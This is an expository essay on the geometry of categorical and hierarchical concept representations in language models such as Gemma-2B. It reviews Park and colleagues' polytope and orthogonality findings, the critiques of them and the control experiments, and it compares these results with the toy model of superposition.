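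The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular part of its own. If ℓ_animal has length 3 and the extra part has length 4, ℓ_mammal has length 5. The bird and fish vectors have the same structure, so the triangle lies in a plane that is perpendicular to the animal vector and passes through its tip, three units from the origin. Park and colleagues describe a larger hierarchy as a direct sum of polytopes, which means that each branching of the tree has its own subspace, orthogonal to the ones above it. For example, the choice between animal and plant is a segment, and the choice among mammal, bird, reptile and fish is a tetrahedron in a subspace orthogonal to that segment.

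### When a category is a simplex

A category is natural in the sense Proposition 9 requires if its *k* members are mutually exclusive and, for any probabilities assigned to them, some context vector produces exactly those probabilities. Proposition 9 shows that the members' vectors then form a simplex with *k* corners, which spans *k* − 1 dimensions. If the four animal classes meet this condition, their vectors form a tetrahedron rather than a flat quadrilateral.

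Park and colleagues prove this for three members and extend the argument by induction. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no step along that line could make fish more probable without also changing the odds of mammal against bird. If they form a triangle, a step towards the fish corner, perpendicular to the opposite side, makes fish more probable and leaves those odds unchanged. The result also follows from counting. Because the three probabilities add up to one, only two can be set freely. The log-odds are linear in the context vector, so setting both independently takes two independent directions, and a category with *k* members needs *k* − 1.

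This condition is much easier to meet than one would expect from the word "natural". If "dog", "sandwich" and "running" are single tokens, the log-odds of "sandwich" against "dog" and of "running" against "dog" are the dot products of the context vector with two difference vectors. Unless these two vectors are parallel, which almost never happens in 2,048 dimensions, we can choose a context vector that gives the two log-odds any values we like. The nonsense category therefore counts as natural, at least if we allow any vector as a context vector, not only those that real texts produce.

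Theorem 4 makes the condition unnecessary. If three mutually exclusive features have exact vectors, each vector has a positive dot product with its own words and a zero dot product with the words of the other two. None of them can then be a weighted sum of the others, so the three tips form a triangle. The same argument works for any number of features, whatever they mean, so the vectors form a simplex whenever they exist. Whether they exist is an empirical question. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reached a similar conclusion by experiment, finding these polytopes "practically everywhere".

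The simplex result also lost prominence as the paper developed. The June 2024 abstract listed it first among the findings. Park, Choe and colleagues also presented it as a main theorem in a poster from the same project, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*. They moved it to an appendix in the October revision, and the final abstract for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, mentions polytopes but not simplices.

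### Finding the vectors in Gemma-2B

To test the theory, Park and colleagues took many hierarchical word sets from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into groups of synonyms and links each group to more general ones. The word set for "mammal" contains every word in any group below "mammal", so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, then kept the 593 noun groups and 364 verb groups with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

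The simplest estimate of a group's vector is the average of its whitened unembedding vectors, but individual words scatter widely around the value this estimate predicts. Park and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction along which the members of a class resemble one another and differ from everything else. The direction is *C*⁻¹*μ*, where *μ* is the group's average and *C* is its covariance matrix, and the length of the vector is the projection of *μ* onto that direction. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ reduces the weight of whatever distinguishes the members from one another, such as size or habitat for animals. Fifty words are far too few to determine a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so Park and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse and shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

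They then estimated each vector from 70 per cent of a group's words and tested it on the other 30 per cent. For most noun groups, the normalized projections of the held-out words were close to 1, and those of random words were close to 0, as Theorem 4 predicts.

Only the held-out words' projections are informative, because nothing in the method forces a projection near 1 for words it never used. When Park and colleagues randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors to words, the held-out projections fell to about 0. Random words will on average project to zero on any vector, because the whitened vectors have an average of zero by construction.

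### Steering along the parent contrast

If the theory is right, adding the vector for "plant to animal" should favour animals over plants without favouring reptiles over mammals. Park and colleagues checked this for three pairs of contrasts. They scaled each parent vector to length one, added it to the context vector, and recorded the average change in the log-odds over all pairs of words, with its standard deviation:

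| Parent contrast added | Change in the parent's log-odds | Child contrast | Change in the child's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the average odds of a reptile against a mammal barely change. Individual words vary more. The standard deviation is 1.22, so the odds of a particular reptile against a particular mammal often change about threefold. Whitening makes the variance 1 in every direction, so the readouts of two random tokens along any vector of length one differ with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Mammals and reptiles therefore differ along the plant–animal contrast almost as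 much as random tokens differ along an arbitrary direction. The support for the theory comes from the averages, which are large for the parent and close to zero for the child.

The experiment is also more modest than the word "steering" may suggest. The change in the log-odds does not depend on the context, so Park and colleagues could compute it from the vectors alone, without generating any text. For this table, they also estimated the vectors from all the words, including those whose odds they then measured.

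### Parents, children and siblings

To examine the hierarchy, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. This cosine was close to 0 across the WordNet nouns, as was the cosine between successive steps down the tree. Part of this orthogonality comes from the estimation method, because a child's words are also among its parent's words, and they ran separate controls for that.

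They also predicted that siblings such as mammal and bird would have similar vectors, because both vectors contain the animal vector. In the example with lengths 3 and 4, if the two extra parts are perpendicular, the cosine between the siblings is 9/25, or 0.36. Park and colleagues show the measured cosines in a heatmap but don't give values in the text. The heatmap resembles a map of distances in the WordNet tree, and closely related groups, including siblings, have higher cosines.

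However, the prediction does not follow from the exact theory. In whitened coordinates, the dot product of the mammal and bird vectors equals the covariance of their readouts across the vocabulary. If Theorem 4 holds exactly, the mammal readout is positive only for mammals and the bird readout only for birds. No word is both, so the covariance is slightly negative. Because mammals and birds make up a tiny share of the vocabulary, it is also close to zero, and the two vectors are almost orthogonal. The dot product of their extra parts must then be negative enough to cancel the contribution of the shared animal part, which in the example means about −9.

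The clearly positive cosines between siblings therefore mean that the vectors are not exact. Most plausibly, the bird vector also makes "tiger" more likely relative to "flower", which the definition forbids. The estimation method would allow this because it computes the bird vector only from bird words and the vocabulary average, without comparing birds with mammals. The test on random words would be unlikely to reveal the problem, since few random tokens are animals. The idea that siblings share their parent's vector is a different claim from Theorem 4, though it may well describe Gemma better.

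The analysis gave largely the same results for the verbs in Gemma and the nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, so the findings are not specific to one model or one part of speech. The cause of this geometry remains an open question. Park and colleagues derive the right angles from how a vector should affect the output, whereas *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces hierarchical geometry to how often words appear near one another.

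### Longer names and inner layers

The method relies on unembedding vectors, which only single tokens have, so it cannot analyze "Babe Ruth" or any other name that spans several tokens. Whitening these vectors gives the right coordinates only for the final layer, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of the inner layers an important open question.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) address both limits with a method they call Linear Hierarchical Encoding. Given the text "Tokyo is part of", the model converts its vector for "Tokyo" in an earlier layer into a vector for "Japan" in a later one. They approximate this computation with a linear map, *o* = *Ws* + *b*, where *s* is the child's vector and *o* the parent's. They obtain *W* by averaging the network's derivatives over many examples. They then use an approximate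 inverse of *W* to run the map backwards from "Japan", which gives a direction in the earlier layer shared by things in Japan.

They applied this to four Llama and Qwen models and to five domains: locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. To rule out memorized examples, they fitted the maps for locations on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They used only facts that the model already answered correctly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the parent direction with the largest dot product was correct in 75 per cent of cases, averaged over the domains. Subtracting the true parent's direction and adding another parent's made the new parent more probable than the old one in 56 per cent of cases. The corresponding figures for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, were 55 and 35 per cent. Random directions of the same length succeeded in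 0.14 per cent of cases.

The method could not always change a category that it could read from a vector. On examples shared by all four models, it identified the right parent for 80 per cent of the organisms in Qwen3 14B, but its edits worked for only 12 per cent. A map fitted to one domain could often decode another, but edits based on it mostly failed there, which suggests that the model represents different hierarchies in different subspaces.

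The most ambitious test changes only the direct parent and then checks the levels above it. After an edit moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Across all such location edits, the country changed in 30 per cent of cases, the region in 56 per cent and the continent in 63 per cent. If the continent changed because the country had changed, it should not change twice as often. Many edits evidently moved a place to the right part of the world but not to the right country. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that changes spread step by step up the tree.

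These experiments add more evidence for linear directions than for polytopes. Sakata and colleagues scale every parent direction to length one, which discards the lengths that Definition 7 requires, and they do not test for right angles between levels. They compare the clouds of parent vectors with persistent homology, which records how clusters merge and loops appear as a ball around each point grows. By this measure, the five hierarchies resembled one another more (an average distance of 1.88) than they resembled random vectors and ordinary text (4.87). The technique can detect a common pattern of clusters, but it would not distinguish a tetrahedron from many other arrangements.

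### Concepts as regions bounded by attributes

A polytope of members also gives little information about why something belongs to a category. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that Park and colleagues treat a concept purely as the set of words that fall under it. Xiong instead draws on formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that defines a concept as a set of objects together with the attributes they all share.

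Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction *d* and a threshold τ. An object with vector *v* has the attribute if *v*·*d* ≥ τ, which places it in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the intersection of several half-spaces. Birds of prey, for example, occupy the region where both "can fly" and "can hunt" hold. Adding an attribute never enlarges the region, so more specific concepts lie inside more general ones. The concepts form a lattice, which means that any two have a most general concept contained in both (their meet) and a most specific concept containing both (their join).

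Every polytope can be described in the same two ways, as the convex hull of its corners or as an intersection of half-spaces. But Xiong's regions differ from the polytopes of Park and colleagues in both their shape and what their points represent. Once a shift of the origin has set all the thresholds to zero, Xiong's regions are cones that extend without limit. A point in Xiong's bird region represents a particular bird, while a point in the triangle of mammal, bird and fish represents a blend of the three classes.

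Xiong tested the idea on animals, plants, foods, events and cognition in WordNet. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the attributes and judged which objects had them, so the results measure agreement with another model's judgements. Each object's vector is an average over its synonyms and over the tokens in each name, since names like "German shepherd" have more than one token. In three models of seven or eight billion parameters, a single direction and threshold per attribute recovered these judgements with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between 70 and 83 per cent, compared with about 45 to 50 for guessing. Inferring which concepts fall under which others was harder. The method scored 77 per cent on animals in LLaMA 3.1 8B, but 57 per cent on plants in Mistral-7B, where simple averages scored 60.

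The examples of joins are convincing. For "dog" and "wolf", the top candidates include "predator", "animal" and "canine". The examples of meets are less convincing. For "horse" and "zebra", the list starts with "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra. The intersection of the two concepts should be empty, but the method seems to have returned animals that resemble a horse.

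## Nonsense categories and shuffled words: what the controls show

In September 2024, three months after Park and colleagues released the first version of their study, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reported the same shapes for made-up categories. Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and three colleagues published a longer critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, on the blog track of ICLR 2025. They call the polytopes and right angles "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". The critics are right about the polytopes. The right angles between a category and its members also appear in random data, but they have a different cause, and a control that removes that cause separates real categories from made-up ones.

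### Categories of random words

The critics ran Park and colleagues' code on the same model, Gemma-2B, and changed only the word lists, using new ones written by ChatGPT. One list contained five "random" categories of roughly a hundred words each. The first began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", and the second with "sandwich", "yo-yo" and "plank". Another list contained six emotions, with words such as "mirth" and "bliss" under joy.

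In the published plot for animals, the words of each class gather near one corner of a simplex. The nonsense words also gathered near corners, and the plots of right angles between parent and child looked much the same as for animals. The critics also tested the real animal lists with a random, untrained matrix in place of Gemma's unembedding matrix. The animal classes still formed a polytope, although this matrix contained no information about animals.

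The critics compared plots by eye and did not report the angles. Their plots, like Park and colleagues' plot of the animal polytope, also display the same words that were used to estimate the vectors. In 2,048 dimensions, one can find a direction that separates almost any hundred words from the rest of the vocabulary, so words used in the fit will end up near their own corner whatever they mean. One reader repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again found simplices, though the random words lay closer to the centre than the animals did.

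### Why random points form a simplex

If we place points at random in a space of many dimensions, each new point has probability zero of landing in the line, plane or larger flat space through the earlier ones, so it adds a dimension. In Gemma's space, this holds for the first 2,049 points. A category with four or five members will therefore form a simplex unless something forces its vectors into a smaller space.

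Even a nearly regular simplex is unremarkable in a space with this many dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, or about 0.022 for Gemma. Four random vectors of equal length are therefore almost orthogonal, and the distances between their tips agree to within a per cent or two. The tips form an almost regular tetrahedron, and the cosine between any two corners, measured from its centre, is close to the ideal −1/3. Finding such a tetrahedron in Gemma is no evidence that the model has organized four concepts or packed them together to save space.

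### Joy and sadness

The critics meant the emotion lists to expose a different problem. They expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but in their plot the joy words scored near zero along the sadness vector. They objected that if opposites are orthogonal, one cannot steer a model both ways along a single direction.

Kiho Park, the first author of the original study, replied that the plot showed the plane of "sadness" and "all emotions" and so contained no information about the joy vector. Park estimated that vector from the critics' own words and found a positive cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, about ten times the spread expected from chance.

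The theory does not predict that the joy and sadness vectors are opposites. The sadness vector represents the choice between sad words and all other words, and most words that are not sad, such as "car", are not joyful either. A context like "She was overcome with" makes both "grief" and "joy" more likely than "car". One would add the joy vector minus the sadness vector to move a model from sadness to joy, and subtract that difference to move it back. The critics' word lists also overlap, since "displeasure" and "disdain" appear under both anger and disgust.

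### How overlapping word lists produce right angles

High dimension does not explain the right angle between a parent vector *p* and the step down to its child, *c* − *p*. If *p* and *c* were unrelated random vectors, they would be nearly orthogonal, but *p* would not be orthogonal to *c* − *p*. The difference contains −*p*, so its dot product with *p* would be about −‖*p*‖². If *p* and *c* had equal length, the angle would be about 135 degrees, a cosine of −0.71.

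The critics' better argument uses a made-up language with six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors are orthogonal and have length one. They call the first three tokens "bleggs" and treat *a* and *b* as two kinds of blegg. If the blegg vector is *a* + *b* + *c*, its dot product with *a* − *b* is 1 − 1 = 0, so the parent is orthogonal to the difference between its children, as the theory predicts for animals. The critics say the blegg vector is also orthogonal to the step from blegg down to *a*, but that dot product is 1 − 3 = −2. The example works if the blegg vector is instead the average (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3, which Park and colleagues' definition of length requires. The dot product is then 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so a meaningless hierarchy satisfies the theorem.

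The critics attribute this to whitening, which spreads the token vectors out. If a vocabulary has no more tokens than dimensions, whitening turns almost any set of token vectors into the corners of a regular simplex. But Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its vectors can only be approximately orthogonal.

Park and colleagues themselves identified the more general cause, set inclusion, meaning that every word in the child's list is also in the parent's. In their illustration, the child's list is {dog, sandwich, running}, and the parent's adds {France, scientist, diamond}. They treat the six word vectors as random, so that all six are nearly orthogonal and have about the same squared length, *d*. If each category's vector is the average of its words, then

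*c*·*p* = 3 × (1/3)(1/6)*d* = *d*/6 and *p*·*p* = 6 × (1/6)²*d* = *d*/6.

*p*·*c* and *p*·*p* are equal, so *p*·(*c* − *p*) = 0. The right angle arises because both averages include the words "dog", "sandwich" and "running". The experiments use a more complicated estimator than an average, but Park and colleagues note that it gives similar vectors.

### The random-parent, shuffled and split-sample controls

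In the October 2024 revision, Park and colleagues added three comparisons across the WordNet nouns. In each, they measured the cosine between a parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. Under the theory, this cosine should be zero.

The first control replaced each true parent with a random one, and the cosines moved away from zero. This rules out high dimension as the explanation for the near-zero cosines with true parents, though the −0.71 calculation shows that the result was largely predictable.

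They next shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "Tuesday". The word lists kept their sizes and overlaps, but the categories lost their meaning. With the full word lists, the cosines were close to zero for both shuffled and real words, so this test cannot distinguish mammals and animals from nonsense categories, as the critics had said.

The third control breaks set inclusion. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from a separate random sample of 70 per cent of the category's words, so a word could be in the child's sample but missing from the parent's. The cosines for real words stayed close to zero, while those for shuffled words fell to about −0.2.

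| Comparison | Real word vectors | Shuffled word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| True parent, full word lists | about 0 | about 0 |
| True parent, separate 70% samples | about 0 | about −0.2 |

The average-based model explains the −0.2. When the vectors are shuffled, a word has a positive dot product with the parent vector only if it helped to produce that vector. On average, 70 per cent of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's, so the child's normalized projection onto the parent is 0.7 instead of 1. If the parent has *r* times as many words as the child, the cosine works out to

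−0.3 / √(*r* − 0.4),

which is −0.2 when *r* is about 2.65, a plausible ratio for neighbouring levels of WordNet.

For real words, the projection must have stayed close to 1, so mammal words left out of the estimate of the animal vector still had about the same projection onto it as the words used to estimate it. Neither set inclusion nor high dimension can produce this match. It has to come from something that animal words share in Gemma.

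The test could have been harsher, because most of the child's words remained in the parent's sample and the shuffled cosine therefore did not fall far. If the samples had shared no words, it would have been −1/√(*r* + 1), or about −0.5 at the same ratio, and a real hierarchy would have had to pass without help from shared words. Park and colleagues repeated all three comparisons for the angle between successive steps down the tree and found the same pattern. Split samples pushed the shuffled cosines well below zero and left the real ones near zero.

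### Which criticisms the revision answered

The first version of the paper had none of these controls, so the September post was a fair criticism of it. Park publicly agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and presented the revision as the response. One of the critics then acknowledged that the new shuffling controls were much better, but was still concerned about what the emotion result meant for steering.

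The longer critique uses the revised paper's theorem numbers, which differ from those in the first version, but it does not discuss the split samples. At ICLR in Singapore in April 2025, the poster for *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* still said that random data gives similar results. This is true of the polytopes, and of the right angles when the vectors come from full word lists, but not of the split-sample test. Park and colleagues presented the shuffled comparison in their talk at the same conference, so the two sides gave incompatible accounts of what random data does.

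### Which findings survive

The vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a tetrahedron, and so do the vectors for unrelated things such as toasters and yo-yos. The simplex theorem may still be correct, but observing a simplex does not support it over the alternative that the vectors are random.

The held-out words are much better evidence, because their projections were near 1 and this pattern disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors. The critics' experiments do not address this result, because the critics never tested words they had left out of the fit.

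The similarity between siblings is also evidence of semantic structure, although it fits poorly with the exact version of the theory. Set inclusion can make a parent resemble its child, but it cannot make mammal resemble bird, because their lists have almost no words in common. With shuffled vectors, only pairs in which one list contains the other stayed clearly similar, and the remaining cosines were close to zero. With the real vectors, siblings were visibly similar.

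The steering results are harder to interpret, because Park and colleagues tested each vector on the same words they had used to estimate it and did not run a shuffled version. With random vectors of typical length and two lists of *n* words each, the parent's log-odds would rise by √(2 × 2,048/*n*) on average. For lists of 150 words, that is about 5.2, about as much as the 5.13 for plants and animals. Set inclusion would also keep the average odds between the children constant, as in the blegg example. The shift of 14.42 for scientist and contestant is harder to dismiss, because even lists of 50 words, the smallest in the study, would give only about 9.

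The split samples give better support for selective steering. The right angles that survive in them imply that adding the animal vector will, on average, leave the odds between mammals and reptiles unchanged. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* also treats the hierarchical geometry as "real and robust", but disputes its cause.

### Random directions in the toy model

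The regular shapes in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues pass the test that the animal tetrahedron fails. Suppose we draw five arrows at random in a plane and treat the first as one corner of a regular pentagon. The chance that the other four each land within five degrees of a different remaining corner is 24 × (1/36)⁴, or about one in 70,000. Five random arrows also do badly at the task the network is trained for, with an average interference penalty of 2.5, about five times that of the pentagon.

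The same is true of the full experiment, which had 400 features in 30 dimensions. If every feature had a random vector of the same length, each would have a dimensionality *D* of about 0.07. In the trained networks, *D* instead clustered at fractions such as 2/5 and 1/2, and it was zero for many features.

A pentagon in two dimensions is informative because it is unlikely to arise there by accident, whereas four vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions will almost always form a tetrahedron. The labels, by contrast, matter only in Gemma, where swapping "dog" with "Tuesday" destroys the results that survived the controls. In the toy model, any five features could form the pentagon equally well.

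## Does one finding explain the other? The triangle as a test

Park and colleagues connect the two findings in one sentence of their related-work section. They note that Elhage and colleagues had seen polytopes in a toy model, and write that their own work "can be viewed in part as giving an explanation for this phenomenon". They don't say which part they mean, and the paper contains no analysis of a toy network.

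The sentence is still in the final version of February 2025. When Park and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR two months later, their slides cited Elhage and colleagues only for the idea that features are directions. In the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) compares the toy model with the earlier theory of Park, Choe and Veitch and asks students whether the two contradict each other.

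### Why the explanation is tempting

The members of a category exclude one another. The toy model's features are independent, but when they are sparse, they almost exclude one another too. At a sparsity of 0.99, when one feature of a triangle is active, the other two are both zero 98 per cent of the time. In the sparse limit that Elhage and colleagues use to explain their shapes, the inputs that matter most have a single active feature. For those inputs, the network only has to recover which feature is active and how strongly, which resembles deciding which class an animal belongs to.

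The toy triangle also has the property Proposition 9 relies on, which is that one member can become more probable without changing the odds among the rest. A step of length one towards one corner raises that corner's readout by 1 and lowers each of the other two by 1/2. If a softmax turned these readouts into probabilities, the odds between the other two would stay the same. Antipodal pairs and tetrahedra behave the same way.

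The argument also explains the fractional dimensionalities. A triangle stores everything about its three features except their sum. If we know that an animal is a mammal, a bird or a fish, one of these features is 1 and the others are 0. Their sum is always 1, so the model doesn't need to store it. In general, *k* exclusive alternatives need only *k* − 1 dimensions, or (*k* − 1)/*k* of a dimension each. For two, three and four alternatives, this comes to 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which are the feature dimensionalities of the pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron in the toy model.

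### The same triangle before and after centring

A language model, however, keeps the sum. The component that the mammal, bird and fish vectors share is the animal vector, which the model needs to distinguish animals from everything else. A small calculation, which appears in neither paper, makes the difference precise.

Suppose the vectors for mammal, bird and fish are

*e*₁ = (1, 0, 0), *e*₂ = (0, 1, 0), *e*₃ = (0, 0, 1),

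every word in a class has the vector of its class, and all other words lie at the origin. The dot product of *e*₁ with a word is then 1 for mammals and 0 for everything else, as Theorem 4 requires. The parent is the mean of the three vectors, *p* = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its dot product with every animal word is 1/3, which is also its squared length, so it follows Park and colleagues' convention for lengths. It is also perpendicular to the step from animal down to mammal, because *p*·*e*₁ and *p*·*p* are both 1/3.

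These three class vectors are orthogonal and span three dimensions. Each has a feature dimensionality *D* of 1, so there is no superposition.

Now subtract the mean from each vector. This removes the component along (1, 1, 1) and leaves

(2/3, −1/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3).

Each centred vector has a squared length of 2/3, and the dot product of any two is −1/3, so the cosine between them is −1/2. The vectors add up to zero and lie in a plane, and *D* is 2/3. If we rescale them to length one, their dot products are the same as those of the toy model's triangle, so we can't distinguish the two cases by any measurement on the centred vectors.

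In Gemma, the cosines between siblings are positive rather than zero. A longer shared component reproduces this. If the shared part has length *a*, and each class also has a part of its own with length *b*, at 120 degrees to those of the other two, then the cosine between siblings is

(*a*² − *b*²/2) / (*a*² + *b*²).

It is positive when *a*² exceeds half of *b*². The vectors (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4) are an example. Subtracting their mean produces the same triangle as before, three times as large.

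| Class vectors | Dimensions spanned | Cosine between two | *D* of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1), (1, 1, 4) | 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Either set after subtracting its mean | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |

*D* is also 2/3 in the middle row, because its formula squares the cosines and so treats +1/2 and −1/2 alike. A feature dimensionality of 2/3 therefore doesn't identify a triangular packing by itself. The right angle between the parent and the step down to a child doesn't identify one either, because it occurs whatever the length of the shared part.

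The shared part has different effects in the two kinds of network because they read their vectors differently. In a language model, a longer shared part lets a context raise the scores of all animal words together. This changes the odds of animals against other words without changing the odds between mammals and birds. In the toy model, a shared part of length *a* adds *a*² to every false readout within the triangle. As long as *a*² is below 1/2, the readouts stay negative and the ReLU removes them, but the shared part still takes up a third dimension that the network could use for other features.

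### How centring gets into the plots

Subtracting the mean is a common step before plotting. Principal component analysis, which finds the flat view that captures most of the spread in a set of points, normally begins with it. Subtracting the mean of the four vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish gives a tetrahedron centred on the origin, whatever the original vectors were. The whitening that Park and colleagues use subtracts the mean of the whole vocabulary instead. Animal words are a small share of the vocabulary, so this leaves most of what their vectors have in common.

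The appendix to their paper contains both views. In one plot, the mammal, bird and fish vectors span the three axes, and the triangle lies away from the origin, at right angles to the animal vector. The other plot adds reptile. Four independent vectors span four dimensions, so a three-dimensional plot has to leave one out. Park and colleagues plot the space spanned by the differences between the vectors, which discards the part they share. By their Corollary 10, all words outside the four classes should then land at the origin, inside the tetrahedron. This tetrahedron looks much like one from the toy model, but the two differ in the dimension that the plot leaves out.

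### Five animal classes in a pentagon

An explanation of the toy model's polytopes would also have to cover the pentagon and the square antiprism, which are not simplices. By Proposition 9, five freely adjustable members need four dimensions and eight need seven, but the pentagon's five vertices lie in two dimensions and the antiprism's eight lie in three.

Suppose a language model placed mammal, bird, reptile, fish and insect at the corners of a regular pentagon, in that order, and gave every word the vector of its class. Adding a vector *u* to the context vector changes the log-odds between two classes by the dot product of *u* with the difference between their corners. We want a *u* that makes mammals more probable and leaves the odds among the other four classes unchanged. It would have to be perpendicular to both the side from bird to reptile and the side from reptile to fish. These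 sides are not parallel, so the only vector in the plane that is perpendicular to both is the zero vector. Adding a component perpendicular to the plane doesn't help, because its dot product with all five corners is zero.

The best available step towards "mammal" goes straight towards its corner. If the pentagon's corners are at distance one from its centre, a step of length one raises the mammal score by 1. It also raises the scores of the neighbours, bird and insect, by 0.309 and lowers those of reptile and fish by 0.809. The odds of a bird against a reptile roughly triple, even though the step was meant to affect only the mammal score.

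Some predictions are impossible in this arrangement. After "It was either a mammal or a reptile, namely a", the model should give equal probability to mammals and reptiles and very little to birds. But the only directions that keep mammals and reptiles equal point directly towards the bird corner or away from it. Moving towards it makes birds the most probable class, and moving away makes fish and insects more probable than either mammals or reptiles.

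A pentagon can still represent near-certainty about one class. Moving ten steps towards the mammal corner makes mammals about a thousand times more probable than either neighbouring class, and the other classes become rarer still. The toy model needs little more than this, because it usually has to restore one active feature at a time and does not have to produce arbitrary mixtures. A pentagon therefore suits the toy model's task, but it is a poor way to represent a category when the model must be able to assign any combination of probabilities to the members.

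Language models cannot avoid such compromises altogether. Only one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens can come next, so together they form one very large category. Giving them arbitrary probabilities would require 255,999 dimensions, and Gemma-2B has 2,048. Proposition 9 therefore cannot apply to the whole vocabulary, though it can apply to a few animal classes.

### Independent concepts and right angles

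Another weakness of the appeal to exclusive features is that it applies to too many features. In the main toy experiment, any two of the 400 features are equally unlikely to be active together, whether or not they share a triangle. If that made three features a category, it would make all 400 a single category, which would need 399 dimensions, and the network has only 30. Exclusivity also cannot explain why features in the same triangle have a cosine of −1/2 while features in different triangles have a cosine of 0.

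If we instead treat the toy features as independent, which they are, Park and colleagues' theory predicts that their vectors are exactly orthogonal. At most thirty such vectors fit into thirty dimensions, so the theory rules out superposition among independent concepts, but Elhage and colleagues found such superposition. The two works don't contradict each other, because Park and colleagues' theorems assume that exact vectors exist, and in a crowded toy network they don't. The theorems therefore can't explain the shapes there.

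Bau presents the toy model and the earlier theory as two answers to the same question, why the vectors for independent features are not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues answer that there are too many features for the space, while Park, Choe and Veitch answer that one has to define the right angle properly, using the causal inner product. Which answer applies depends on how many vectors there are. If two arrows in a plane are 60 degrees apart, stretching the plane in the right direction makes them perpendicular. But no stretching can make three arrows in a plane perpendicular to one another, because the plane has only two dimensions. Whitening a regular triangle or pentagon changes only the length of the arrows, because they are already spread evenly around the centre.

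If the theory required independent concepts to be only approximately orthogonal, many more of them would fit into Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, and the conflict would disappear. But the theory still would not explain antipodal pairs, whose cosine of −1 is as far from orthogonal as two directions can be. Park and colleagues' results do describe one property of the toy model's simplices, that each corner can rise without changing the odds among the others. They do not explain why training produces simplices from unrelated features, why the shapes are regular, or why pentagons appear.

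### Looking for a theme among packed features

Someone who expects every polytope to be a category will look for meaning in which features are packed together. Suppose a researcher finds that the features "is written in French", "mentions a bridge" and "contains a year" in a real network have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If the network has merely packed three rare features together, a feature for volcanoes could have replaced the one for bridges without raising the loss, just as exchanging two features in the toy model leaves the loss unchanged. The researcher could still easily conclude that the triangle represents travel guides, because people are good at finding themes. The language models that researchers now use to label features are good at it too, so a plausible label is weak evidence that the triangle is a category.

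The mistake becomes more serious if the researcher tries to use the theme. In a category, the average of the corners represents the parent, so adding it to the network's activations makes animals in general more probable. In a triangular packing, the average is zero, but with measured vectors it will be a short leftover whose direction depends mostly on estimation errors. If the researcher scales this leftover up to a normal length and adds it to the activations, the effect will be arbitrary, and the researcher may well mistake it for a discovery about travel guides.

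Packed features in a real network can have something in common, because correlations affect which features share a subspace. The triangle alone does not show whether they do, so one would have to check how often the features occur together in text.

### Reading a category as a sign of crowding

The opposite mistake can arise with the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish in a language model. After centring, they form something close to a regular tetrahedron, with cosines near −1/3 and a *D* of about 3/4. Someone familiar with the toy model might wrongly conclude that the network had only three dimensions available for the four features, so each got three quarters of a dimension. They might then recommend a wider network.

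But subtracting the mean removed the fourth dimension from the data, although the network still had it. Gemma-2B has more than 957 dimensions, so the 957 noun and verb groups that Park and colleagues studied do not require superposition on their own. Gemma surely represents many more features than these, and it may be short of dimensions overall, but the tetrahedron is not evidence of that. A wider network would also need to distinguish four animal classes, and their vectors would still form a tetrahedron.

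Treating the negative cosines as interference would be a similar error. Projecting a mammal word onto the centred fish direction gives a negative readout. In the toy model, a negative readout for an inactive feature is interference that the ReLU has to remove, because the presence of one feature carries no information about another. For animals, the negative readout is correct, because a word that names a mammal does not name a fish.

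Before centring, the overlap between siblings is positive, which can also be mistaken for harmful interference. A mammal word has a positive readout along the bird vector partly because mammals and birds are both animals. Park and colleagues note that such overlaps may cause problems for sparse autoencoders, which are used to find separate features for animal, mammal and bird. They recommend describing the same information with the vectors for animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal, which they expect to be cleanly separated.

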